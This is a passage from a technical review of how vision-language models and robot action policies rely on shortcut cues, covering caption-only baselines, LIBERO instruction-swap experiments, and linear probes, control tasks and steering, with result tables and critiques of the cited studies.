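|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.7% | 2.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69.9% | 1.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9% | 39.6% | 42.5% |

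Every model gave the answer that matched the prior more often than the answer in the false text. Larger Qwen3-VL models followed the false text much less often than smaller ones, while the share of answers that matched the prior fell by less. A test that counted only right and wrong answers would not have shown this difference.

The order of the options weakens the result. The prior's answer is always option A, including in the two checks, while the image's answer and the text's answer swap between B and C. A model that always chose A would pass both checks and appear to follow its language prior 100% of the time. Rotating the answers through all three positions would solve the problem.

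Lu and colleagues also calculated results from the probabilities that the models gave to each option. These results agreed closely with those from the chosen answers, but any preference for the letter A would affect both.

Poor perception is another possible explanation, as in the counting tests above, because the first check uses only an ordinary picture. A useful control would be to show the model the same unusual picture without the false statement. If the model chose "eight" without the statement and "six" with it, the text would be the likely cause. If it chose "six" both times, it may have miscounted.

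Misleading cues can also be stylistic. *PragMatch* tests whether four open VLMs can recognise sarcasm in a caption that accompanies a picture. The researchers added lexical markers such as "ironic" or social-media features such as hashtags to captions that were not sarcastic, and altered text within the images. These edits often affected the models' answers, and edits to text in the images had the largest effect. The researchers treat the correct answer as unchanged in every case, which is reasonable for an ordinary hashtag but debatable for "ironic", since a reader could fairly take the word as evidence of sarcasm. An invariance test is valid only if people agree that the edit does not change the correct answer.

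### False captions that a model can reject without the image

Rewriting text can add new cues. Many tests of dual encoders pair a picture with a true caption and a slightly altered false one, often called a hard negative. These tests are meant to check whether the model understands how words combine, for instance which of two people is wearing white. Older benchmarks made the false captions by automatically replacing or rearranging words, which produced sentences such as "The grass is eating the horse."

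In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that such captions are easy to reject without the picture. They scored captions with two text-only models, one for plausibility and one for grammar. Choosing the caption with the higher score beat the best of 17 CLIP models on 9 of 10 existing tasks.

Their replacement, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 pairs of captions for COCO photographs. ChatGPT wrote the false captions under instructions to keep them sensible and fluent, and people removed any that were true of the picture. Hsieh and colleagues then balanced the remaining pairs in three steps:

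1. For each pair, they subtracted the false caption's plausibility score from the true caption's, and did the same for grammar.
2. They placed the pairs on a grid, with the two differences as its axes.
3. They matched each cell with the one on the opposite side of zero and randomly removed pairs from the fuller cell until the two held equal numbers.

After this, choosing the more plausible or more grammatical caption is no better than guessing.

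The balancing removes only the cues that those two models measure. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, tested SugarCrepe with other text-only models. The grammar model used in the filtering scored 52.7%, close to chance, but two related models scored about 68%, and Flan-T5-XL, a general language model, scored 79.5%. The researchers also trained their own model on captions alone, first from the web and then from COCO:

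| How the false caption differs | CLIP, with the image | Caption model, without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Added object | 77.2% | 98.1% |
| Added attribute | 68.2% | 99.2% |
| Replaced object | 90.9% | 71.1% |
| Replaced attribute | 80.0% | 74.8% |
| Replaced relation | 69.2% | 81.7% |
| Swapped objects | 61.4% | 72.4% |
| Swapped attributes | 64.0% | 78.8% |
| Average | 72.9% | 82.3% |

Length is an important cue when the false caption adds something. A language model gives each token a probability, and the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is lower for longer captions. Choosing the caption with the higher sum, LLaMA-2-13B was right on 92.0% of the pairs with an added object. When Udandarao and colleagues used the average per token, which corrects for length, it was right on only 16.3%.

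These results show that the captions contain usable cues, but not that CLIP uses them. CLIP did much worse than the caption model on added objects, so it did not fully exploit the cues available there. It did much better on replaced objects, where the picture clearly helped. The main risk is misjudging improvements, because a new model could gain accuracy on SugarCrepe by learning to detect added words.

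Other benchmarks have the same problem. In *PragMatch*, the sarcastic captions come from social media, while a language model wrote the literal descriptions. A classifier given only the captions identified sarcasm with 99.6% accuracy. The tests with added words and hashtags avoid this problem by comparing each caption with an edited version of itself, so differences between sources cannot explain a changed answer.

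### Models trained to reject edited captions

Developers have also used edited captions as training examples to teach models to distinguish small differences in meaning. If every edited caption in the training data is false, the model can learn to reject edited captions regardless of what they mean.

In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024), Kamath and colleagues tested models on "hard positives", edited captions that remain true, such as those with a word replaced by a synonym. Models trained on false captions wrongly gave these rewordings lower scores. The training had made them more sensitive to changes of meaning, but partly by making them more sensitive to edits in general. Hsieh and colleagues found that such training helped much less on SugarCrepe than on older benchmarks, which suggests that some of the earlier gains came from detecting badly written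 captions.

Including correct rewordings in both training and testing makes this shortcut less useful, especially if the same tool writes the true and false versions. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking all the captions from one source and checking them by hand, because filtering with a single model leaves other cues in place.

They also recommend testing images and captions in groups, as the earlier benchmark Winoground does. Each group has two images and two captions, and each caption is true of only one image. A model that always prefers the same caption will be wrong for one of the images, so it can never get the whole group right. The images need the same care, because a model may be able to tell a generated picture from a real photograph without using the caption.

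## Changing the instruction given to a robot

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a VLM that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. Shortcuts are easy to see in VLAs because a researcher can start a simulated robot from the same scene many times and change only the instruction. The new instruction can be a paraphrase, an empty string, scrambled words or a different task that is possible in the scene. If alphabet soup and tomato sauce are both in view and the instruction asks for the sauce, the object the arm reaches for shows which cue the policy followed.

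### Scenes that give the task away

The simulated tests below all build on LIBERO, a benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects such as bowls, bottles and drawers. Its tasks come in suites, and Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, point out that the suites differ in how much the scene reveals about the task:

- In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task.
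- In LIBERO-Object, each task has its own arrangement of target and distractors, so the layout identifies it.
- In LIBERO-Spatial, ten tasks share one goal and differ only in where the objects start, so the scene again identifies the task.

Let *A* be the movement, *L* the instruction and *O* the camera images. The information that the instruction adds about the movement has an upper limit:

$$I(A;L\mid O)\le H(L\mid O)$$

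The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction once the images are known. For ten equally common tasks in one scene, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. In LIBERO-Object it is close to zero, so a policy could imitate every demonstration without using the instruction. Ahmed and colleagues make the same argument about images, with the roles reversed.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested three policies with the instruction removed. The fourth suite, LIBERO-Long, has longer tasks.

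| Policy | Average with instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 83% | 98% | 10% | 85% |
| π0 | 94% | 28% | 27% | 3% | 16% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 68% | 57% | 10% | 72% |

The last four columns give success without an instruction. Fang and colleagues conclude that all three policies retain high performance, but π0's average fell to 18.5%. As with a correct answer in a blind test, success here shows only that the missing input was unnecessary. The policy might still follow an instruction that conflicted with the scene.

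### Robustness mistaken for understanding

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite LIBERO's instructions, for example by adding irrelevant chat or replacing an object's name with a description. Across ten policies, success fell by 25 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of change. Changing the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position lowered success far more. OpenVLA-OFT seemed especially robust to the rewritten instructions, with its success rate falling only from 97.1% to 81.5%.

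Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the policies might understand varied language, pick out keywords, or make little use of the instruction. They thought the keyword explanation unlikely, because replacing object names with descriptions hardly lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success. They then changed the target in both the instruction and the success criterion, so that "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce" in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and recordings showed that the arm still tended to move towards the original target.

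The apparent robustness was misleading because a policy that ignores its instruction is also unaffected by rewording, as with the captions in the previous section. The drop after rewording is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much success depends on the instruction. In the results of Fang and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT lost 28 points when the instruction was removed, so the 16 points it lost to rewording are more than half of what it could lose. π0 lost 33 points to rewording and 76 without an instruction, or about 44%. By this measure π0 was more robust to rewording, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of tasks.

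The same figures contradict Fei and colleagues' claim that the models tend to ignore instructions completely, since rewording an instruction would not affect a policy that ignored it. Fei and colleagues also report that removing the instruction significantly hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance only on the long tasks, whereas Fang and colleagues found the collapse on LIBERO-Goal. The Goal result is more credible because Xie and Alanwar also found it in their own tests.

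### Swapping the instruction in a fixed scene

Xie and Alanwar ran 21,350 simulated episodes with OpenVLA-OFT. They kept the starting state, replaced the instruction with one for another task possible in the same scene, and degraded the new instruction in steps. They checked the final state against the success condition of every task, so they could classify each episode as completing the instructed task, the scene's usual task or neither.

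On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT followed the new instruction. They repeated the test with π0.5 in 5,400 further episodes, and its results were similar:

| Form of the new instruction | OpenVLA-OFT completes it | π0.5 completes it |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97% | 97% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 96% |
| Content words only | 74% | 82% |
| Some words dropped | 67% | 77% |
| Gibberish or empty | 10–13% | 7–12% |

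In the last row, where the instruction was unreadable, each policy fell back on a default task. For OpenVLA-OFT, this was turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. A policy appeared to follow the instruction only when the instruction happened to be for its default task, so these results don't show any remaining understanding.

On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT completed the scene's usual task in 97–100% of the swapped episodes and the instructed task in 0–1%, even when the instruction clearly named another object in view. A single version trained on all four suites also followed 98% of swapped instructions on Goal and none on Object. It is therefore too broad to conclude that the model ignores instructions, since the same network follows them in one kind of scene but not in another.

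π0.5 behaved differently on LIBERO-Object. It completed the instructed task in 28% of swapped episodes, the usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. With unreadable instructions it still completed the usual task in 62–72% of episodes. The instruction was thus often unnecessary, yet a conflicting one greatly changed the outcome. A test with empty instructions alone would have understated how much π0.5 uses them.

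The contrast between suites suggests that policies ignore an instruction when the scene already identifies the task, but the suites also differ in other ways. To test the cause directly, Xie and Alanwar trained a policy on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every image. Each of the ten tasks had its own colour, so the square identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. They trained a control policy on images without the square.

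The tagged policy did not use the square. It completed 92% of instructions that conflicted with the square, compared with 93% for the control. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task indicated by the square in only 7–8% of episodes, compared with 3–6% for the control. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the base model could already use instructions, which left little for the square to improve. The training was also fairly light, with 15,005 steps that adjusted the network only through small added components, so longer training might have given a different result.

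### New tasks in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, around such conflicts. Its 50 tasks give new but feasible instructions in LIBERO's layouts. Some instructions refer to objects that appeared only in the background during training, and others to objects that did not appear at all. The researchers scored contact with an object separately from task completion, for both the instructed task and the scene's usual one.

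| Policy | Touches the instructed object | Completes the instructed task | Touches the usual object | Completes the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

All three policies mostly did what the demonstrations had shown in that scene. π0 did so in 45% of episodes, although it scored only 18.5% on the standard tasks with no instruction. An empty instruction may disrupt π0 because it is unfamiliar, much as a blank picture can disrupt a VLM. If so, a low score without an instruction is weak evidence that a policy relies little on the scene.

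Fang and colleagues tested whether the usual object attracts the arm by removing it from the 15 scenes of one suite and keeping the new instructions. Average contact with the instructed object rose from 39% to 64%, and completion from 20% to 40%. But removing any object also leaves fewer for the arm to touch by accident and fewer in its way, so a matched control would remove an irrelevant object instead.

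### "Do something"

In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered the instruction in several ways and counted how often two policies still completed the scene's original task.

| Instruction | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 95% |
| Paraphrase | 91% | 95% |
| Same words in random order | 89% | 95% |
| Most words masked | 8% | 55% |
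| Empty | 25% | 50% |
| "Do something" | 26% | 47% |

Shuffling the words made little difference, but this does not show whether the policies understand sentences, because the words alone usually identify a LIBERO task. A test that distinguishes keyword matching from the use of grammar would need pairs such as "put the bowl on the plate" and "put the plate on the bowl". π0 did worse with a heavily masked instruction than with none, so the mask symbols themselves must have interfered with its behaviour.

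"Do something" specifies no task, so any success above chance must come from the scene. Doing the usual task is a reasonable response to such a vague request, not disobedience. However, Zhan and colleagues treat higher success with this instruction as greater robustness. Their modified version of π0, which is meant to reduce the influence of the scene, completed the usual task in 62.5% of "Do something" episodes, up from 26%. They warn that this modification may make a robot hesitate when a command is vague, but in their results the modified model acted on the scene more often.

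### When the instruction overrides the object's position

A policy can use the instruction as a shortcut. In LIBERO's demonstrations, the tomato sauce is in the same place whenever it is the requested object, so a policy can learn to go to that place when the instruction mentions "tomato sauce", without locating the object in the image.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, used two tests on five LIBERO-Object tasks to distinguish this shortcut from reliance on the scene. In one, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. In the other, they kept the scene unchanged and requested a different object, choosing cases where that object was not in its usual place. They recorded where the gripper first closed.

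| What the policy follows | Object moved, same request | Same scene, new request |
|---|---|---|
| The scene's usual task | The object's old place | The place of the scene's usual target |
| The named object's usual place | The object's old place | The new object's usual place |
| The object in the image | The object | The new object |

When the object moved, five of the six policies tested went to its old place in 796 of 800 episodes and never to the object itself. As the table shows, that result fits either shortcut. The new requests separated the two:

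| Policy | Episodes | Scene's usual target | Requested object's usual place | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

All six policies failed almost completely to reach the right object. The three π policies still clearly responded to the instruction, while OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA did not respond to it at all.

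This helps to explain the results of Xie and Alanwar for π0.5 on LIBERO-Object. In some of the 42% of episodes in which it completed neither task, π0.5 may have reached for the place where the named object usually stands. The 30% in which it completed the usual task are also ambiguous. LIBERO-Object puts its targets in one of only two places, so the named object's usual place is often where the scene's usual target stands. In such a scene, a policy that responds to the name by reaching for that object's usual place will pick up the usual target and appear to have ignored the instruction.

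π0.5 does make some use of the object's current position. It reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes, although in 14 of these the object stood in the other familiar place, so the reach may not have depended on seeing it. In a further test on LIBERO-Goal, Zhang and colleagues moved objects to new positions and left the old places empty. π0.5 reached every object moved by less than 20 cm, 55% of those moved 20–30 cm and 24% of those moved further. They suggest that the instruction first draws the arm towards the familiar place and that vision then corrects the movement nearby.

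### What a failed task leaves unclear

When a robot does not bring the tomato sauce it was asked for, it may have ignored the request, misunderstood it, gone to a remembered place or failed to make the movement. Success rates do not distinguish these causes, but different controls can.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy ignores the instruction | Swap the instruction in the same scene | The movement stays the same |
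| It misunderstands the wording | Request the same task in the words used in training | The task now succeeds |
| It goes to a remembered place | Move the named object | The arm goes to the old place |
| It cannot perform the movement | Record the first object grasped as well as completion | The arm grasps the right object but does not finish the task |

OpenVLA-OFT's behaviour on LIBERO-Object is a clear case of the first cause, because the policy completed a task that nobody had requested. An episode is much harder to classify when the robot completes neither task. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects by less than 20 cm on LIBERO-Goal, the first object π0.5 gripped was always the right one, but it completed only 47.5% of the tasks. Those failures came after it had chosen the target, so they are not evidence of a shortcut in choosing it.

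In a test with a real robot arm, Fang and colleagues used cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta. The cans have the same shape and the same grasp works for all three, so reaching for the wrong one is not a failure of motor skill. The researchers trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations for one can and one demonstration for each of the others. π0.5 still sometimes reached for the wrong can when asked for one of the two less familiar ones. It might have been unable to tell the cans apart, or the instruction might have had too little influence on the arm.

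Amplifying the instruction's effect can help to separate these possibilities. Fang and colleagues computed the movement that a policy predicts with the instruction and the movement predicted without it, then exaggerated the difference:

$$a=a_{\text{without}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}})$$

Setting *ω* to 1 gives the ordinary policy. If a larger value sends the arm to the right object, the policy had connected the instruction to that object but given the connection too little weight. On LIBERO-CF, amplification raised π0.5's contact with the instructed object from 31% to 41%, but OpenVLA-OFT's only from 4.7% to 5.8%. Amplification had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT because its movements barely depended on the instruction.

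Amplification can also strengthen the wrong response. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to π0.5 after moving the alphabet soup, the robot reached for the soup in only 5 of 50 episodes, down from 21, and in most of the others it reached for the soup's old location. It worked better to block the instruction's direct influence on the movement and strengthen its influence through the image. Without further training, this raised success with moved objects on LIBERO-Object from 17% to 41%, so many of the original failures were not due to a missing skill.

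A policy can also misunderstand only part of an instruction. *Perturbot* (Liu, Sima et al., 2026) describes "noun lock-in", in which a familiar noun triggers its usual action even after the verb changes. For example, a policy that has only ever picked bowls up, and never pushed them, may grasp a bowl when asked to push it. To test for this, a researcher should change the noun and the verb separately and check that the policy can push other objects.

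Liu and colleagues also propose a score that compares predicted movements without running the robot. *R* measures how much the prediction changes after an edit that should not matter, such as a paraphrase. *S* measures how much of the required change it makes when the correct action does change, based on expert recordings of both actions. Both range from 0 to 1, and the score is

$$GF=\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}$$

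A policy that ignores the instruction has *R* = 0 and *S* = 0, so it scores 0. An ordinary fine-tuned π0.5 scored 0.24 on edits to the instruction, and a version trained with more detailed captions scored 0.47. The score uses only predicted movements, so a dropped object or a poor grip later in the task cannot lower it. A low score can still have more than one cause, since a policy that has never learned to push will also fail to predict a push.

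## Reading cues from the model's activations

A wrong count of an animal's legs can come from poor perception or a strong prior, as the counting tests above showed. A linear probe can help tell these causes apart by testing whether the right count can be read from the model's activations.

### How to train a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a VLM encodes which of two objects is higher in a picture. The procedure has four steps:

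1. Run the model on many labelled questions and save the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token before the answer.
2. Set some of the questions aside for testing.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations for the remaining questions.
4. Measure its accuracy on the questions set aside, then repeat for other layers.

The classifier is usually a logistic regression:

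$$p(y=1\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here *h* is the activation vector and *y* is the label, such as 1 for "above" and 0 for "below". Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* but leaves the VLM unchanged. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the prediction depends only on how far *h* lies along it.

The interpretation of a probe's accuracy depends on the test items. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) trained linear probes to predict the usual colour of 708 kinds of object from the activations of image encoders. They tested the probes on kinds of object left out of training, so a probe could not succeed just by learning that bananas are yellow and then recognising more bananas.

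With colour photographs, accuracy was 77% for one encoder, DINOv2-B. When the researchers turned the photographs grey and evened out their brightness, accuracy was still 44%, compared with 14% for always choosing the most common colour. They also turned photographs of unusually coloured objects grey, and the linear probes could recover the objects' usual colours from these but not the unusual ones. The encoders therefore carry information about an object's usual colour that does not come from visible colour. A linear probe that predicts "yellow" from a photograph of a banana may partly be detecting what kind of object it is.

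### Control tasks

A classifier can also learn an association that the model does not encode. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, introduced control tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog", for example, might always count as a verb. A classifier can do well on this task only by memorising the tags. The selectivity of a classifier is

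$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes trained on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer tagged words slightly more accurately than probes on its second layer, but were much less selective. They also found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

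*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving each word a single tag, when a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for a control task is therefore pure memorisation, so the task is a poor match for the real one. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

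A control task also cannot detect when a classifier reads a related property instead of the intended one. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this with artificial text and activations that did not contain the concept the classifier was trained to predict. When the concept was unrelated to the model's main task, the classifier scored about 50%, as it should. As the researchers increased the correlation between the two in the data, its accuracy rose because it was using the main-task feature.

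### When the linear probe takes a shortcut

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* gives a clear example of linear probes reading a local cue from a VLM's activations. The researchers drew diagrams of five coloured shapes, or nodes, each labelled with a letter and some joined by arrows. They used a linear probe to predict the colour of node A from the activation for a single image patch. In early trials, accuracy reached 100% at some patches because the probes were reading the colour of the patch, whether or not it belonged to node A. Node A was in the same place in every diagram within a test set, so the colour at that place was always the right answer.

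To fix this, the researchers added an equal number of training diagrams without a node A and labelled them "absent". The correct answer for a red patch in one of these diagrams is "absent" instead of "red", so local colour alone no longer predicts the label. The linear probe can now succeed only if the activation also contains information about which node the patch belongs to. They report that this solved the problem.

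The corrected linear probes could still recover the direction of the arrow between nodes A and B from Qwen3-VL-8B's activations, although the model's own answers about it were only 54% correct (chance is 50%). The criterion was lenient, since accuracy only had to exceed chance and each layer was scored at its best position. With many positions, the best one will exceed chance by luck. For most properties, accuracy also rose sharply at the words in the question that name the nodes, which is better evidence.

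### From encoded to used

Even a linear probe without such faults does not show whether the model uses the information it encodes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies of language models that reached different conclusions on this point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening in the network.

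One such intervention is steering. In its simplest form, the researcher averages the activations for each of two answers and adds the difference to a new activation:

$$h' = h+\alpha\,(\mu_{\text{above}}-\mu_{\text{below}})$$

Here *μ* is the average activation for questions with that answer, and *α* sets the strength. If this moves the model's answers towards "above" more than a random vector of the same length does, the direction can influence the answer.

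In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) used steering on ten VLMs to find the layers at which information about an object's position begins to affect the answer. They asked each model which quarter of the picture contained an object, and changed the activation at the word naming that object. Changes in roughly the first eight layers had almost no effect on the answer, but changes in middle and later layers affected it. The largest effect was in Janus-Pro-7B, where steering moved answers to the target quarter 32.5 percentage points more often than a random vector did. They conclude that position is encoded several layers before it can affect the answer, though they rely on a previous study for the early encoding instead of measuring it again.

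With "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt, steering at that word no longer immediately affected the chosen option in eight of the ten models. But in InternVL3-8B it still raised the target option's score, so the information had not disappeared. A model can therefore encode a property and use it with one prompt but not another.

Steering shows that a direction can change the model's answer, but the direction may encode something other than information from the image. It could reflect a language prior or a bias towards one answer option, and amplifying either can raise accuracy.

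### Linear probes, steering and a grey image

*Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared a linear probe, steering and a blind test on the same 1,047 questions from ViewSpatial-Bench. The questions asked where one object is relative to another from the camera's viewpoint, with 518 about left and right, 376 about above and below, and 153 about front and back. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose between two options presented in random order, so chance was 50%.

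The researchers trained linear probes on the activation at the last token before the answer. They then tried to improve the model's vertical judgements by amplifying what these activations encoded. In layers 20 to 24, they selected the 64 neurons whose activity best distinguished "above" from "below" and added their combined signal back to the activations:

$$h' = h+\gamma\Big(\sum_i s_i\,a_i(x)\Big)\,d$$

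Here *a*ᵢ(*x*) is the activity of neuron *i* on question *x*, *s*ᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on which answer the neuron favours, *d* is the vertical direction and *γ* is the strength. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every question, whereas this method adds more when the neurons respond strongly. Similar changes were made for the other two kinds of judgement.

| | Horizontal | Vertical | Depth |
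|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the linear probe | 85% | 94% | 77% |
| Model's accuracy with the image | 82% | 59% | 31% |
| Model's accuracy with a grey image | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| Gain from amplification with the image | 3 points | 21 points | None |
| Gain from amplification with a grey image | About 0 | 19 points | About 0 |

Without the grey image, the vertical results would suggest that the model had visual knowledge it wasn't using in its answers. The linear probe recovered the right answer 94% of the time, but the model gave it only 59% of the time. Amplification raised the model's accuracy to 79% and barely affected its horizontal judgements. Amplifying layers 2 to 6 instead had no effect, so the improvement was specific to the later layers.

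Amplification helped almost as much with a grey image, which rules out this interpretation of the gain. Nearly all of the improvement came from something other than the picture. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers tried different values of *γ* on the test questions. This may have inflated the 21-point gain, but it does not explain why the gain hardly depended on the image.

### Three regimes

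Liao and colleagues use the difference between accuracy with the real image and with a grey one to sort judgements into three regimes:

- Grounded: accuracy is above chance with the image and falls to chance without it, as for horizontal judgements.
- Inverted: accuracy is below chance with the image and rises towards chance without it, as for depth.
- Prior: accuracy is about the same with and without the image, as for vertical judgements.

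The model's depth answers depend on the image, but the image makes them worse. A test that only recorded whether accuracy fell without the image would miss this inverted regime.

Horizontal accuracy might have fallen because the grey rectangle was an unusual input that disturbed the model. To check this, the researchers also used black images, noise, scrambled patches and a real image from another question of the same kind. They scored the results by balanced accuracy, which means computing accuracy separately for questions with each of the two correct answers and averaging the two figures.

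| Image supplied | Horizontal | Vertical | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct image | 82.6% | 69.8% | 31.6% |
| Grey | 50.7% | 70.3% | 46.3% |
| Scrambled patches | 54.1% | 60.5% | 48.9% |
| Image from another question | 50.7% | 68.6% | 45.7% |

The image from another question, the control closest to a normal input, gave nearly the same results as grey, so unfamiliarity does not explain the three regimes. Scrambling the patches lowered vertical accuracy by 9 points, although Liao and colleagues count this result as agreeing with the other controls. With 376 questions, a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may only mean that scrambled images disrupt the model.

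### What the linear probe may have read

Liao and colleagues attribute the 94% to a default towards "above" that the linear probe can read, but a fixed default cannot explain it. If the model treated every question alike, a linear probe could not tell the questions apart from its activations, and the model's balanced accuracy would be 50%. With a grey image the model reached 70%, so it must have used the wording of the questions. It probably relied on the names of the objects, since a lamp, for example, is usually above a table.

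The model also leans towards answering "above". It was right on about 99% of the questions whose correct answer was "above" but only 40% of those whose correct answer was "below", which made up 69% of the total. The reported gains imply that amplification raised accuracy on the "below" questions to roughly 70%, while accuracy on the "above" questions stayed over 90%. Amplification therefore seems to have worked mainly by overcoming this lean, so that the objects' names determined more of the answers.

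The source of the linear probe's 94% is still uncertain. The model may have inferred the answer from the text, or it may have encoded visual evidence that it did not use, as Zhou and colleagues found with leg counts. The linear probe may also have learned from its own training questions that lamps are above tables.

The researchers compared the linear probe with one trained on shuffled answers, which scored 63%. This comparison does not rule out learning from names, because shuffling the answers question by question destroys any link between names and answers. A control task like the one Hewitt and Liang proposed would give each pair of objects a random answer and keep it the same throughout. Researchers could also check by holding out whole kinds of object, as Chen and colleagues did. To test whether the linear probe used visual information, they could train and test one on activations from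 runs with grey images. If it still scored 94%, visual information would not be necessary for that score.

Another of their results does show a gap between what the activations encode and what the model uses. Steering along the linear probe's direction had about a third of the effect of steering along the difference between the class averages. Removing the probe's direction from the activations left vertical accuracy almost unchanged at 58%, while removing the difference between averages lowered it to 50%. The model's answer therefore does not depend mainly on the direction that best predicts the right answer.

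### Why depth answers were worse than chance

The linear probe identified depth correctly 77% of the time, but the model answered correctly only 31% of the time. The information needed to tell front from back seems to be present but to push the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which got 21% of depth questions right, rotating the activations by about half a turn raised accuracy to 77%, close to the 79% that reversing every answer would give. Other models either needed additional training to correct their answers or improved much less.

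Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored below chance, at 33%, when the options were changed from "front" and "back" to "closer" and "farther". It scored 99.5% on the What'sUp benchmark's front-and-behind questions about objects on a table, and 73% on 3DSRBench questions about which object was closer to the camera. So a general inability to judge depth does not explain the low score. Liao and colleagues suggest that the model learned a convention for describing directions that conflicts with ViewSpatial's.

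An error in the benchmark's answer key could also explain the results. If the labels for front and back were reversed, a model that identified depth correctly would score below chance on ViewSpatial and well elsewhere. Better models would often score lower, as larger models did in two of the three families the researchers compared. Rewording the questions would not help if the labels came from the same key. Having people answer the depth questions would test for such an error.

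### Results from fourteen models

The researchers repeated the tests on another thirteen open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They report the same three regimes in every capable model, but the evidence differs between the three kinds of judgement.

Horizontal judgements are the most consistent. Eleven of the fourteen models scored between 66% and 88%, and the other three were at chance. For depth, six models were clearly below chance (22–38%), three were slightly below it (42–46%) and five were close to it (47–53%). With 153 questions, the standard error is about 4 points, so only the first six models' scores are firm evidence of inversion.

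Vertical accuracy ranged from about 56% to 95%. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest score, but Liao and colleagues still classify its vertical judgements as a prior. If the model scores about as well without the image, the object names nearly determine the answers, and these questions are a poor test of vision. The classification applies only to this set of questions. On What'sUp, Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged whether an object was on or under another with 99.5% accuracy, which fell to 48% when it received the wrong image.

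### What a blank image cannot settle

As with the blind tests above, accuracy can be the same with and without the image even when individual answers change, because the image may correct some answers and make as many others wrong.

When accuracy is near chance in both conditions, the model may be following a prior or guessing. On 3DSRBench's questions about height, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 56% with the correct image, 56% with a grey one and 54% with the wrong one. Liao and colleagues classify this as a prior, but a model that couldn't judge height would score about the same.

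The "grounded" label also does not specify which visual cue the model uses. A model would count as "grounded" whether it identified tennis from the net or from the players' actions.

### Looking for answers that ignore an available image

Asadi and colleagues showed that models answer confidently when the image is missing, and suggested that the same process may operate when the image is present. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of that process in the activations of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B while the models had the image.

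They first had to label answers as using the image or not, which nobody can observe directly. They ran each question with and without the image and applied these rules:

- An answer is "mirage-like" if the model gives the same answer both times in similar words.
- It is "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model expresses uncertainty or states that it cannot answer.
- All other cases are ambiguous, and the researchers left them out.

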